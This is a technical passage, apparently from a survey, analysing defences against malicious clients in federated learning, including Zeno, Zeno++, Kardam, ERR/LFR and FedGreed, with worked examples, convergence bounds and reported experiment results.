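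LFR and ERR can also reject different clients, because an update can lower the loss while raising the error rate. Suppose a model for a two-class task gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 on each of two validation images, and an update changes these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.45. The average loss falls from 0.60 to 0.42, so the update looks helpful under LFR, but the model now misclassifies one image, so the update looks harmful under ERR. Union discards updates that either method rejects.

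The loss is also sensitive to single examples. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.60 to 0.001 on one image in 100, the average loss rises by 0.064. A fall from 0.64 to 0.60 on all 100 images raises it by about the same amount. One mislabelled or very unusual image in the validation data could therefore decide which clients the server rejects, whereas under ERR that image could change the error rate by at most 0.01.

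### Does masking explain the failure with Krum?

Masking occurs when one malicious client hides the effect of another, so removing either one alone seems to make no difference. Krum is especially prone to masking because it selects only one update.

When the server leaves out a client that Krum did not select, Krum will usually select the same update as before. Models A and B are then identical, so the client's impact is zero. Only the selected client can have a substantial impact. If that client is malicious, Krum selects one of the 19 near copies when the server leaves out its update, and the combined model barely changes. All 100 impacts are then zero or very close to it, whether the server measures loss or error.

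The server still has to discard 20 clients. If it chooses them roughly at random, it will discard about four malicious clients and 16 honest ones, leaving 16 malicious clients among 80. That is still 20%, and the near copies continue to support one another. Under the trimmed mean, by contrast, an honest value takes the place of a missing malicious client's, so the server can see the improvement.

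The results mostly fit this explanation. If LFR fails because the impacts are close to zero, its advantage over ERR should be small with Krum. LFR had 0.58 against ERR's 0.62 with Krum, compared with 0.12 against 0.21 with the trimmed mean. If chance largely determines which clients each rule discards, ERR and LFR should often pick different ones, and Union should remove many more than 20 clients. Krum is the only combining rule with which Union clearly beat LFR.

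Masking does not obviously explain why ERR and LFR helped at all with Krum. Krum may select the crafted model by only a narrow margin, so that in some rounds random rejections are enough to make it select an honest update instead. This is a guess, because Fang and colleagues did not report the impacts or which clients the server discarded. They say Krum is more vulnerable than the other two rules because it relies on a single client's model, but that alone does not explain why the rejection step could not fix the problem.

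A direct test would use the same attack and the same 100 examples but score each update alone. The crafted model is a step in the wrong direction on most parameters, so it should raise the loss when the server tries it by itself, and its near copies could not mask the increase. Zeno also averages many updates, so there would be no single slot for the copies to fill.

A likely reason for the other weak results, where the Krum attack was used against the trimmed mean or the median, is that Krum selects only updates close to honest ones, so the crafted models have to be mild. With the trimmed mean, they raised the error only from 0.12 to 0.15. When client data are non-identical, some honest clients probably look more harmful than that on 100 examples, and LFR discards them first. Masking by copies does not explain these results, because the trimmed mean and the median use information from many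 clients, so no single copy can replace another exactly.

### What later studies tested under these names

Later papers often use "LFR" or "Fang" for a simpler rule. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes LFR as removing the clients whose own models have the highest loss on the server's validation data. *Beyond Denial-of-Service* (2026) likewise describes "Fang-ERR" and "Fang-LFR" as testing each uploaded update without comparing combined models. Ranking clients this way is much closer to Zeno without a size penalty. It also avoids masking through a combining rule, so good results for it are not evidence that leave-one-out scoring works.

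Valadi and colleagues got fairly good results from their version of LFR, which discarded 40% of the clients in every round. They tested it on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each of 3,597 writers is a client, with 10% of the clients trying to increase the model's loss. LFR removed every malicious update that had a noticeable effect. But it discarded 12 of the 30 clients in each round, although only about three were malicious, and the model was less accurate than one trained with FedVal, which weights clients by their scores and needs no fixed number to discard. LFR also gave almost full protection when 10% or 20% of the clients taught a CIFAR-10 model to label horses as deer. With 40% of the clients malicious, the model failed to converge. The server picks clients at random each round, so some rounds will contain more malicious clients than LFR discards.

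The false rejections lowered accuracy even without an attack. The drop was slight for LFR on CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data. On FEMNIST, where writers differ in style and in which characters they supply, LFR settled at a lower accuracy than FedVal. Fang and colleagues had warned that their rules would make the model slower to learn from new data, because updates based on it may look malicious.

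Valadi and colleagues also tested non-identical data by removing two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 70% of the clients. Most methods had almost no accuracy on those two classes, but LFR did somewhat better, probably because clients with all ten classes had lower loss on the server's balanced validation data. In the earlier example, scoring by loss worked against the client with mostly sevens because the validation data hardly covered that digit. FedVal and *FLShield* (2023) address this by measuring the loss separately for each class.

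Validation loss also doesn't measure privacy risk. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in another client's training data. The malicious client trains on the target records with wrong labels and mixes in correctly labelled examples to make its update look normal. If an honest client holds one of those records, its training corrects the mistake, and the attacker can see that the model now labels the record correctly.

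Mo and colleagues ran this attack on Texas100, a dataset of hospital discharge records, against a defence they call "Fang", which combines ERR and LFR. The attacker guessed correctly for 93% of the records when client data were identically distributed and 95% when they were not, compared with about 90% under plain averaging and 89% to 91% under Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates. The defence therefore gave no protection and may have helped the attacker slightly. This kind of attack hardly changes the model's overall performance, so a server that checks only loss and error has little to detect.

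*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks in 2,040 settings, but did not include ERR, LFR or Zeno. FLTrust was the only defence tested that uses clean data on the server. The attack that Fang and colleagues designed against Krum was among the most damaging on CIFAR-10.

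## How does Zeno++ judge updates that arrive one at a time?

Zeno, ERR and LFR all choose what to discard by comparing the clients of one round, so the server has to wait until the round is over. Asynchronous training has no rounds. The server changes the model whenever an update arrives, so it has no other updates to rank the new one against. Zeno++, which Xie and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, adapts Zeno to this setting. The server scores each update on arrival and applies it only if the score reaches a fixed threshold.

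### Training without rounds

A synchronous round lasts as long as its slowest client. If nine phones finish in a second and the tenth takes a minute, the server updates the model once a minute. In asynchronous training, each client fetches the current parameters, computes a gradient g and sends it, and the server immediately takes the step x_new = x − γg. The nine fast phones could then send 540 updates in that minute. Synchronous training may not even be possible in federated learning, because some clients are offline most of the time, as Yang and Li (2023) point out in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*.

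Updates that arrive one at a time can be stale. While a client computes, the server applies other clients' updates, so the client's gradient belongs to an older version of the model. The delay of an update is the number of steps the server has taken since the client fetched its parameters. In the earlier one-parameter model with loss x² and γ = 0.1, suppose a slow client fetches x = 1 and computes the gradient, 2. Meanwhile, 13 fresh updates from other clients bring x down to about 0.055. If the server now applies the old gradient, x jumps to −0.145 and the loss rises about sevenfold. The client computed its gradient honestly and correctly, but its update looks as harmful as a malicious one.

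Asynchrony also helps attackers directly, because a malicious client doesn't have to compute anything and can send updates faster than honest clients do. Taking the median of the last ten updates is no defence, since one client may have sent all ten. Capping each sender's share is unreliable too, because a malicious client can lie about its identity. A synchronous server can partly counter such lies by dropping every update whose sender appears twice in a round, but under asynchrony an honest client may have good reason to report many times. A bound on the number of malicious clients then gives little protection, since one client in a thousand could supply most of the updates.

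Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) proved in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* that a single malicious client can prevent convergence if the server sets no limit on how many updates in a row it accepts from one client and honest clients can be arbitrarily slow. The malicious client may be faster than everyone else, so the server may receive only its updates and follow them in any direction. The proof assumes that the server has no independent way to check a direction, so a defence can either limit how often each client contributes or give the server such a check.

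### Limiting the senders

Damaskinos and colleagues proposed Kardam, the first method for asynchronous training with malicious clients. It uses no clean data and accepts only updates that pass two filters.

The Lipschitz filter assumes the loss is smooth, meaning that a small change in the parameters can change the gradient only a little. The server divides the change in the gradient by the change in the parameters and compares this ratio with those of all m clients. If it expects q malicious clients, it rejects an update whose ratio would fall among the q highest.

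The frequency filter stops flooding. The server looks at the new update and the last 2q it accepted, and rejects the new one if any q clients account for more than q of those 2q + 1. All 2q + 1 updates therefore have to come from different clients, because a client that appeared twice would, together with q − 1 others, account for q + 1. With q = 3 and ten clients, a fast client has to wait until the server has accepted updates from six others before it can contribute again. Damaskinos and colleagues leave open whether the filter is too harsh, and note that it can force clients to more or less take turns.

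The server then shrinks each surviving update according to its delay, for example by dividing it by one plus the delay. This helps even when every client is honest. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with updates arriving 12 steps late on average, training diverged without this shrinking but converged with it.

Kardam's guarantee requires that fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, and the server has to know who sent each update. In tests by Damaskinos and colleagues, a server that expected three malicious clients among ten rejected between 19.6% and 27.9% of updates when all ten were honest. When three clients sent −10 times the gradient, the server rejected all of their updates. Damaskinos and colleagues did not report how many honest updates it rejected in that run.

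Yang and Li's method also limits the influence of clients that send often. The server assigns clients to B buffers, averages the updates in each, and changes the model only when every buffer holds at least one update. It combines the buffer averages with a rule such as the trimmed mean. Yang and Li argue that a server without data has to limit how often it updates, since otherwise a client that sends often enough will control the model. But the method still requires that malicious clients can reach only a minority of the buffers.

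### Zeno+: a full score and a fixed threshold

A server with validation data can test the direction of an update, whoever sent it and however old it is. Xie and colleagues first describe a simple version, Zeno+, mainly to explain the idea. The server handles each arriving update in four steps:

1. It computes the average loss f_s and its gradient on a scoring batch of n_s validation samples, at the current parameters x.
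2. It rescales the update to the length of that gradient and keeps its direction. The result is g.
3. It takes a trial step with g and computes the descent score on the same batch, as in Zeno.
4. If the score is at least −γε, it takes the step x − γg. Otherwise it discards the update and waits for the next one.

The constant ε is zero or a small positive number, so the threshold is zero or slightly negative. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is −0.01, which allows updates that seem to do very slight harm.

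Unlike Zeno, Zeno++ rescales each update, so the sender doesn't control the length of the step and an attacker gains nothing by multiplying its update by ten or a thousand. Rescaling also helps with staleness. In the example with x = 0.055, the server's own gradient is 0.11, so the server shrinks the stale update from 2 to 0.11 and x moves to 0.044 instead of −0.145. With many parameters, though, rescaling corrects only the length of a stale update, and the direction may still be out of date.

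As a result, the size penalty is no longer larger for long updates. Every update that the server tests against the same gradient has the same length and receives the same penalty, so the penalty only shifts the threshold.

For every arriving update, Zeno+ requires the server to compute a gradient on n_s samples and then one more loss on the same samples. If n_s equals the clients' batch size, the server does more work on each update than the client that sent it, and it has to do this for all clients at once. Xie and colleagues considered this too slow for practical use and did not test Zeno+.

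### Zeno++: a cheaper estimate

Zeno++ keeps the rescaling and the threshold but removes most of the computation. Instead of taking a trial step, the server uses a first-order estimate, which ignores the curvature of the loss. For a small step, the loss falls by about γ⟨∇f_s(x), g⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors.

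The server also stops computing a fresh gradient for every update. It stores one gradient, v, and uses it to test every update that arrives until a background process replaces it. An update passes if

γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

Because g and v have the same length, their inner product is ‖v‖² times the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing by γ‖v‖² turns the test into a condition on the angle alone:

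cosine ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

Xie and colleagues used ρ = 0.002, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 for image classification, so the minimum cosine for accepting an update was 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖². This minimum is always below 0.02. It is zero, a right angle, when ‖v‖² is 5, and negative when v is shorter. Roughly, the server accepts any update within 90 degrees of its own gradient. Zeno++ either applies an update in full or drops it, whereas FLTrust gives better-aligned updates more weight.

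### Three updates, two rejections

Consider the two-parameter model at (2, 0) again, with the settings above. The loss ½‖x‖² is 2 and the true gradient is (2, 0). The server's stored gradient is v = (2.4, 0.7), which differs slightly from the true gradient because the scoring batch was noisy and the model has moved since the server computed v. The length of v is 2.5, and the threshold is −0.01.

| Sender | Update as sent | After rescaling | γ⟨v, g⟩ | Penalty | Score | Result |
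|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest, stale | (3, 4) | (1.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.4875 | accepted |
| malicious | (−20, 0) | (−2.5, 0) | −0.6 | 0.0125 | −0.6125 | rejected |
| honest, stale | (0.7, −2.4) | (0.7, −2.4) | 0 | 0.0125 | −0.0125 | rejected |

The first client computed its gradient when the parameters were (3, 4). Its update still points in a useful direction, and applying it moves the model to (1.85, −0.2). The loss falls by 0.27 to 1.73, compared with an estimated fall of 0.50. Ignoring the curvature accounts for only 0.03 of the difference, and the rest comes from the error in v.

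The malicious update is the one from the Zeno example, −10 times the true gradient.

The last row shows a false rejection. This client's gradient is also out of date, but applying it would have lowered the loss to 1.89. The gradient is at right angles to v, so the penalty alone pushes its score just below the threshold. If the server had used the true gradient instead of v, the update would have passed easily, with a score of about 0.10.

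### Refreshing the server's gradient

A background process recomputes v whenever the server is idle, or after every k steps, so v is never more than k steps behind the model. Xie and colleagues suggest setting k to the number of clients, so that ideally the server refreshes v once all of them have reported. Their proof of convergence requires a limit on v's delay but not on the clients' delay. However, the proof counts only accepted updates, so it does not rule out a long wait if attackers send nearly all the updates.

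With n_s = 128 and k = 10, the server computes an average of 12.8 single-example gradients per step, a tenth of what a client computes for one update. It can do this in parallel with the clients, so the extra work need not slow training. A smaller scoring batch would reduce the work further but make v noisier, while a larger k would reduce it but make v older. In the experiments, larger values of k slowed convergence.

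Zeno++ protects less well than Zeno against updates tailored to the scoring batch, because its server computes v before the updates arrive and reuses it. The server must therefore keep v secret from attackers, although anyone who sees the model before and after a single step can find v's length by dividing the distance the model moved by γ.

### The image experiments

Xie and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10. They randomly chose 2,500 of the 50,000 training images as the server's validation data and divided the other 47,500 randomly among ten clients. Clients and server used batches of 128. To simulate asynchrony, they gave each update a random delay between zero and a maximum, which they set to 5, 10 or 15 steps. They averaged results over ten runs, each lasting 200 passes through the training data.

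The experiments compared Zeno++ with Kardam, undefended asynchronous training, and a Server-only baseline that trains on the server's 2,500 images without any clients. In the attack, 4 or 8 of the ten clients sent −10 times the correct gradient.

Without an attack, Zeno++ converged a little more slowly than undefended training and faster than Kardam, and its lead over Kardam grew as the delay increased. With 4 malicious clients, it was only slightly slower than attack-free undefended training. With 8, it slowed further but made reasonable progress, while Kardam and undefended training both failed.

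Xie and colleagues also measured the false-rejection rate, the share of honest updates that the server discarded:

| Malicious clients | Maximum delay | Zeno++ | Kardam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 47.4% | 80.6% |
| 0 | 10 | 49.4% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 47.9% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 15 | 56.7% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 5 | 52.7% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 15 | 60.5% | 99.8% |

Kardam rejected all the malicious updates, as Damaskinos and colleagues had reported, but it also rejected 99.8% of the honest ones. The clients compute about 74,000 updates in 200 passes. With 4 malicious clients, about 44,500 of these are honest, so Kardam accepted roughly 90 honest updates in the whole run.

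### Was the test fair to Kardam?

Kardam's guarantee doesn't cover the runs with an attack, since 4 malicious clients in ten is already more than a third, so these runs don't contradict the proof. Xie and colleagues regard the guarantee's conditions as unrealistic, which is a fair criticism of the method.

Kardam's high rejection rate is harder to explain in the runs without an attack. Xie and colleagues configured Kardam for two malicious clients, so the Lipschitz filter should have rejected about 20% of updates. The frequency filter probably accounts for much of the remaining rejections. With these settings, it rejects any update whose sender also sent one of the last four accepted updates. If ten clients report in random order, this rule alone rejects 40% of updates. The two filters together would then reject about half of the updates, which is still well below 80.6%.

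Yang and Li later tested Kardam with 30 clients, 3 of which sent −10 times the gradient, on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network. They set it to expect 3, 8 or 14 malicious clients:

| Expected malicious clients | Honest updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.12% | 51.08% |
| 8 | 56.53% | 56.44% |
| 14 | 89.07% | 89.08% |

At every setting, the filters treated the two groups alike. At the highest setting, the frequency filter rejected about 85% of all updates. These figures conflict with the finding that Kardam rejects every malicious update, but support Xie and colleagues' broader conclusion that it cannot protect training against this attack. When all 30 clients were honest, Kardam trained about as fast as undefended training and lost only a little accuracy.

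### Why does Zeno++ reject half of the honest updates?

The required cosine was never above 0.02, so a false-rejection rate near 50% means about half of the honest updates were nearly at right angles to v or pointed away from it. The server and the client each estimate a gradient from 128 images, and much of each estimate is sampling noise. Independent noise vectors with very many entries are almost perpendicular, so the signal common to both estimates produces only a small cosine. Delay weakens that signal further, which fits the higher false-rejection rates in the runs with a maximum delay of 15.

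Training without an attack slowed only a little, so the discarded half of the updates apparently contributed little. Discarding honest updates matters more when few clients are honest. With 8 malicious clients and a maximum delay of 15, about 8% of arriving updates are both honest and accepted, if all clients report equally often.

A high false-rejection rate also bears on the malicious updates. In this attack, each one is a flipped copy of an honest update, and rescaling removes the factor of ten, so its cosine with v is the negative of the honest update's cosine. The server therefore accepts the flipped version whenever the honest version's cosine would have been below −0.02. Xie and colleagues say Zeno++ filters out most of the harmful updates, but they give no rate. For that to be true, a large share of the honest updates that the server rejected must have had cosines in the narrow band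 between −0.02 and 0.02. Flipped updates that pass are not necessarily harmful, however, because they point to the same side as the server's gradient, and honest updates that point the other way may be noisy or stale.

Xie and colleagues also trained a small language model on WikiText-2, a collection of more than two million words and symbols from Wikipedia articles. Zeno++ rejected only 10.1% of honest updates, against 99.9% for Kardam. It converged as fast as undefended training when there was no attack, and slightly slower than that when 4 or 6 of the ten clients flipped their gradients. The settings were quite different, with a learning rate of 20, ρ = 10, ε = 2 and batches of 20, so the low rejection rate can't be attributed to the task alone. The paper gives the same two percentages for 0, 4 and 6 malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 the rates changed with the number of attackers, so the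 language-model figures may come from only one of the three runs.

### What does the server-only baseline show?

Zeno++ applies only updates that agree with the server's own gradient, so Xie and colleagues tested whether the server could use that gradient directly, without the clients. This baseline, Server-only, did badly on both the training and the test images, even though they tuned its learning rate and reported its best results. Zeno++ did much better, even under attack.

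The angle condition helps explain the difference. If an accepted update has a cosine of 0.1 with v, only a tenth of its length lies along v, and the part perpendicular to v is 99.5% as long as the whole update. Nearly all of the step comes from the client's images, and the server uses its own images only to decide whether to accept it. This is how the server can use 2,500 images to vet updates computed from 47,500 others. It also gives a malicious client a lot of freedom, because v doesn't constrain the perpendicular part.

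Server-only is also a useful minimum standard. No client can harm it, so a defence that uses clean data has to beat it to justify involving the clients. Kardam did worse than Server-only under attack. Xie and colleagues describe this as doing worse than a single honest client, which if anything understates the problem, because an honest client had 4,750 images, nearly twice as many as the server.

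The baseline is much less informative about how good the validation data must be. The server's images were a random sample of the same dataset that supplied the clients, and the clients' shares were random too, so v was an unbiased estimate of the gradient that honest clients were computing. The runs did not include validation data from another source or clients with non-identical data, either of which would make updates harder to judge. They also used only one size of validation dataset. With far more images, Server-only might have trained a good model by itself, and with far fewer, v might have been too noisy to filter anything. Yang and Li left Zeno++ out of their experiments partly because its performance depends heavily on how many examples the server stores. They also object that storing training data on the server, as Zeno++ requires, increases the risk of privacy leaks and may create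 legal problems in federated learning.

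## How many updates should the server keep?

In Zeno, the operator chooses b, the number of updates the server discards, which must be at least q, the number of malicious clients. An operator who does not know q will want to add a margin. Xie and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that quantifies the harm from this margin, and later methods try to remove the need to guess. A Zeno++ server judges each update alone, so it does not have to decide how many to keep.

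### Zeno's convergence theorem

The theorem limits how the true loss F changes in one round. It needs four assumptions:

- The scoring batch gives the right loss on average.
- The loss on any single example is smooth. Between two points a distance d apart, it rises above its straight-line prediction by at most Ld²/2 and falls below it by at most |μ|d²/2, where μ is negative for a non-convex loss.
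- An honest update equals the true gradient on average. Its expected squared distance from the true gradient is at most V, and its expected squared length is at most G.
- The operator sets γ to at most 1/L, sets ρ = βγ²/2 with β greater than |μ|, and chooses b no smaller than q and less than m.

Malicious updates can be anything. Under these conditions:

E[F(x_new)] − F(x) ≤ −(γ/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + γ(b − q + 1)(m − q)V/(m − b)² + (L + β)γ²G/2

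The first term is the progress that a step along the true gradient ∇F(x) would make. The last term contains γ², so a small enough learning rate makes it negligible next to the progress. The middle term contains γ only once, so a smaller learning rate does not shrink it relative to the progress. It is also the only term that depends on b and q.

Xie and colleagues then apply the bound over T rounds with γ = 1/(L√T). The average squared length of the true gradient is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus 2(b − q + 1)(m − q)V/(m − b)², which does not shrink with more training. Their conclusion that Zeno converges as fast as training without failures holds for the 1/√T term, but the standard analysis of fault-free averaging has no constant term at this learning rate. Even with b = q = 0, when Zeno is plain averaging, the constant is 2V/m, so some of it must come from the proof.

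### How the proof works

The proof first removes the malicious updates from the calculation and then treats the rest as ordinary gradient descent:

1. It compares the updates rank by rank. Because b ≥ q, each update that the server keeps scores at least as well as the honest update of the same rank.
2. It moves from single updates to their average, with the size penalty covering any harm from downward curvature. The loss after the server's step is then at most the average loss after trial steps with the best m − b honest updates, plus βγ²/2 times their average squared length. No malicious update appears in this limit.
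3. It moves back from those single honest updates to their average, v̄. Smoothness adds Lγ²/2 times the same average squared length, which completes the last term of the theorem.
4. It treats v̄ as a gradient step. The loss falls by at least (γ/2)‖∇F‖² − (γ/2)‖∇F − v̄‖². Here the proof replaces the scoring-batch loss with the true loss, which is the move that Molodtsov and colleagues dispute.
5. It limits the distance between v̄ and the true gradient. The ranking chose which honest updates go into v̄, so they are not a random sample. The proof allows for the worst possible choice of the b − q honest updates to leave out, and this gives the middle term.

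There is also a small error in Step 3, which applies the limit G to updates that the ranking has selected. G only limits honest updates in general, and the selected ones could be longer. Correcting this would multiply G by up to (m − q)/(m − b), which leaves the form of the result unchanged.

### What a margin costs

When b equals q, the middle term is γV/(m − q), which is ordinary sampling noise after averaging all the honest updates. It grows quickly as b rises above q. For m = 20, the term divided by γ is:

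| Discarded (b) | Kept | No malicious clients | 8 malicious | 12 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.05V | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 4 | 16 | 0.39V | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 8 | 12 | 1.25V | 0.083V | no guarantee |
| 12 | 8 | 4.1V | 0.94V | 0.125V |
| 16 | 4 | 21V | 6.8V | 2.5V |

With 8 malicious clients, raising b from 8 to 12 makes the term 11 times larger. In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues used b = 9 against 8 malicious clients, which makes the term 0.20V. They also used b = 16 against 12 malicious clients, which makes it 2.5V, or 20 times its value at b = 12 with the same 12 malicious clients.

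The formula doesn't apply where the table has no guarantee. With q = 8 and b = 7, the server would keep 13 updates from a round with 12 honest clients, so at least one would be malicious, and it could be a vector of any length. The formula still gives zero, which wrongly implies that keeping a malicious update does no harm.

The bound is far too pessimistic about honest updates. If the server discarded honest updates at random, the noise term would be V/(2(m − b)). With no malicious clients, that is 0.025V at b = 0 and 0.031V at b = 4, an increase of a quarter, whereas the table shows a nearly eightfold increase. The proof has to cover the case where the server discards exactly the updates whose errors would have cancelled those of the others. A ranking by loss is unlikely to do this, because the score depends mostly on how far an update moves along one direction, the gradient of the scoring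 batch, and noise in other directions hardly affects it. This fits the experiment without failures, where Zeno with b = 4 converged as fast as the mean.

The constant is hard to take literally because real training is so noisy. In the Zeno++ runs, about half of the honest gradients had a cosine below roughly 0.02 with the server's gradient. Two independent estimates of the same gradient have a typical cosine of about ‖∇F‖²/(‖∇F‖² + V), so V would be about 50 times ‖∇F‖², ignoring delays. If Zeno's clients were as noisy, the theorem would guarantee no progress even with 8 malicious clients and b = 8, although training works in practice. The table is therefore more useful for comparing values of b than for predicting accuracy.

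Adding clients doesn't always reduce the term much. With 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, it is 0.0083V at b = 80, a tenth of its value for 20 clients in the same proportions. At b = 120 it is 0.77V, only slightly below the 0.94V for 20 clients. If the margin grows with the number of clients, the bound keeps an error that averaging does not remove. Larger client batches help because V is inversely proportional to the batch size.

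### Zeno's own tests of b

Xie and colleagues varied b, the number of discarded updates, from 8 to 18 with 8 label-flipping clients out of 20, and found little difference. Over that range, the theorem's middle term rises about 400-fold, from 0.083V to 33V, while random discarding would raise the noise only sixfold. This is good evidence that the theorem overstates the harm of discarding more updates than there are malicious clients.

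The test used only values of b of at least 8, so it doesn't show what happens when b is too low. It also didn't include clients with different data, where discarding an honest update can lose information that no other client has.

### When clients hold different data

Xie and colleagues prove a second corollary for non-identical client data. The true loss F is now the average over the data of all m clients, including those the server discards. The constant part of the bound becomes:

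4V/m + 4bG/m + 2b²(m − q)G/(m²(m − b))

The two new terms depend on G, which limits the length of an honest update, not just its noise, so larger client batches do not remove them. The fraction b/m is the share of clients that the server ignores in a round. The penalty remains even when b equals q, because the server also loses whatever the model could have learned from the malicious clients' data.

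For 20 clients with b = q = 8, the constant is about 1.9G + 0.2V. This bound adds no information, because the assumptions already imply that the squared length of the true gradient never exceeds G. The term 4bG/m alone reaches G once the server discards a quarter of the clients' updates. The experiments on clients with different data had 8 or 12 malicious clients out of 20, so the corollary does not guarantee the reasonable progress Zeno made in them.

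### Is it safer to guess too high?

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied what happens when the server misjudges the number of malicious clients. They consider rules that compare updates with one another, without validation data, and assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. They prove that if b is below q, the error can be arbitrarily large and training can diverge. If b is at least q, the best achievable error is proportional to b·D/(m − q − b), where D measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ.

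A simplified version of their argument shows why guarding against malicious clients can increase error even when every client is honest. Suppose 12 of 16 clients have data that fit best at w = 0 and the other 4 have data that fit best at w = −1, with the same squared-error loss. The best single answer for all 16 is w = −0.25. A rule that must withstand any 4 malicious clients has to be able to ignore those 4, since they could all be lying, so it may settle at 0. The added error disappears if D is zero.

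In their experiment, 16 clients trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, and the server combined the results with a trimmed mean that dropped the b highest and b lowest values of each parameter. Either no clients or 4 clients were malicious, and the malicious ones uploaded random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent for nearly even and very uneven splits of the ten classes among the clients:

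| b | No malicious, even | No malicious, uneven | 4 malicious, even | 4 malicious, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 79.6 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 77.7 | 47.3 | 75.8 | 49.8 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

With 4 malicious clients and an even split of the data, guessing one too low reduced accuracy by 50 percentage points, while guessing three too high reduced it by less than 2. With an uneven split, guessing one too low reduced accuracy by 43 points and guessing three too high reduced it by 11. Guessing too high was therefore less harmful in both cases, but it still did considerable harm when clients' data differed. With no malicious clients and an uneven split, setting b = 7 reduced accuracy by 22 points. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) focus on this last case in *On the Tension between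 Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, and Chen and colleagues also report that performance worsens as b rises.

At b = 3, accuracy fell to 25.7% or lower even though the trimmed mean still removed most of the noise. If the malicious values lie outside the honest range and are equally likely to be high or low, one remains after trimming only when all 4 fall on the same side, which happens for one parameter in eight.

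This should only partly carry over to Zeno. A Zeno server that underestimates q by one also has to average in a malicious update, so a large random update should be just as destructive, though an unscaled sign flip might do little harm. Overestimating q should do less harm in Zeno, because Zeno drops b updates, whereas the trimmed mean drops 2b values for each parameter (14 of 16 at b = 7). A Zeno server also has clean data, which it could use to check whether the clients it would ignore are useful. But it would have to measure the loss of the combined model, and Zeno scores each update alone.

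### Letting the loss decide where to stop

In August 2025, two papers from largely the same research group proposed ways for the server to choose in each round how many updates to keep, using loss on clean data. In both, clients send whole models after several local training steps.

In *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), the server ranks the models by loss. It starts with the best model, adds the others one at a time in ranked order, and tests the average after each addition. It stops at the first model that fails to lower the loss and keeps the previous average. With m clients, this takes at most 2m − 1 loss evaluations.

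Suppose the loss is ½‖x‖² and three honest clients return the models (0.5, 0.4), (0.4, −0.6) and (−0.3, 0.7), while a malicious client returns (4, 0). The losses are 0.205, 0.260, 0.290 and 8. The average of the two best models has a loss of 0.106, and adding the third lowers it to 0.034. Adding the malicious model would raise it to 0.67, so the server keeps three models, without needing an estimate of q.

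The rule depends on honest models erring in different directions, so that averaging cancels their errors. After a single small gradient step, the models barely differ and the loss is nearly linear between them, so averaging a better model with a worse one gives a higher loss than the better one alone. In the example with five updates, FedGreed would keep only the best, because adding the second-best would raise the loss from 1.585 to 1.62. FedGreed therefore suits clients that do a lot of local training, but not the one-gradient rounds for which Xie and colleagues designed Zeno.

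Stopping at the first running average that doesn't lower the loss can also leave out useful clients. Kritharakis and colleagues describe the goal as finding the best of all m running averages, but their algorithm doesn't test the ones after that point. In the example with 16 clients, suppose each sends its own best answer and the server's data represent all of them. The 12 models at 0 come first, and averaging two of them leaves the loss unchanged at 0.25, so the server stops at once. The average of all 16 would have been −0.25, with a loss of 0.19. Testing every running average would find this better model and take few extra loss evaluations.

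FedGreed's loss on the server's data is never higher than that of the best single model, so it is never higher than that of any honest client's model. Kritharakis and colleagues also state that the true gradient stays within a bounded error, but they omit the proof.

They tested FedGreed with 10 clients, of which 3, 5 or 8 were malicious, over 50 rounds with attacks starting at round 10. The server used half of the test images for scoring and the other half for measuring accuracy. Krum and Multi-Krum received the exact number of malicious clients. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over the rounds after the attack began and over three runs, for 3, 5 and 8 malicious clients in that order:

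| Clients' data | Attack | FedGreed | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| moderately skewed | label flipping | 63, 62, 52 | 50, 23, 6 |
| moderately skewed | added noise | 63, 62, 33 | 63, 11, 10 |
| highly skewed | label flipping | 44, 38, 17 | 23, 21, 15 |
| highly skewed | added noise | 10, 10, 10 | 24, 16, 10 |

Without an attack, FedGreed reached about 65% accuracy on moderately skewed data and 50% on highly skewed data, within about a point of plain averaging. It seems to have avoided the accuracy loss that Chen and colleagues measured for the trimmed mean because it can keep every client, though the networks and data splits differed.

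On highly skewed data, added noise reduced FedGreed's accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. On FMNIST, a set of small clothing images, it scored 19% with 3 malicious clients, while Multi-Krum scored 80%. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a client with very unusual data may make little progress on the server's data, so a malicious model can have a similar loss and rank first.

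Cross-entropy can rank a useless model ahead of one from an honest client that has only a few classes. A model that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of 2.30. Suppose an honest client has data from only two of the classes, and its model labels those correctly but gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 on the other eight. Its loss on a balanced dataset is about 5.5, so it ranks behind the useless model. If the useless model ranks first, FedGreed starts from it, and adding honest models may not lower the loss immediately.

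### Splitting clients into two groups

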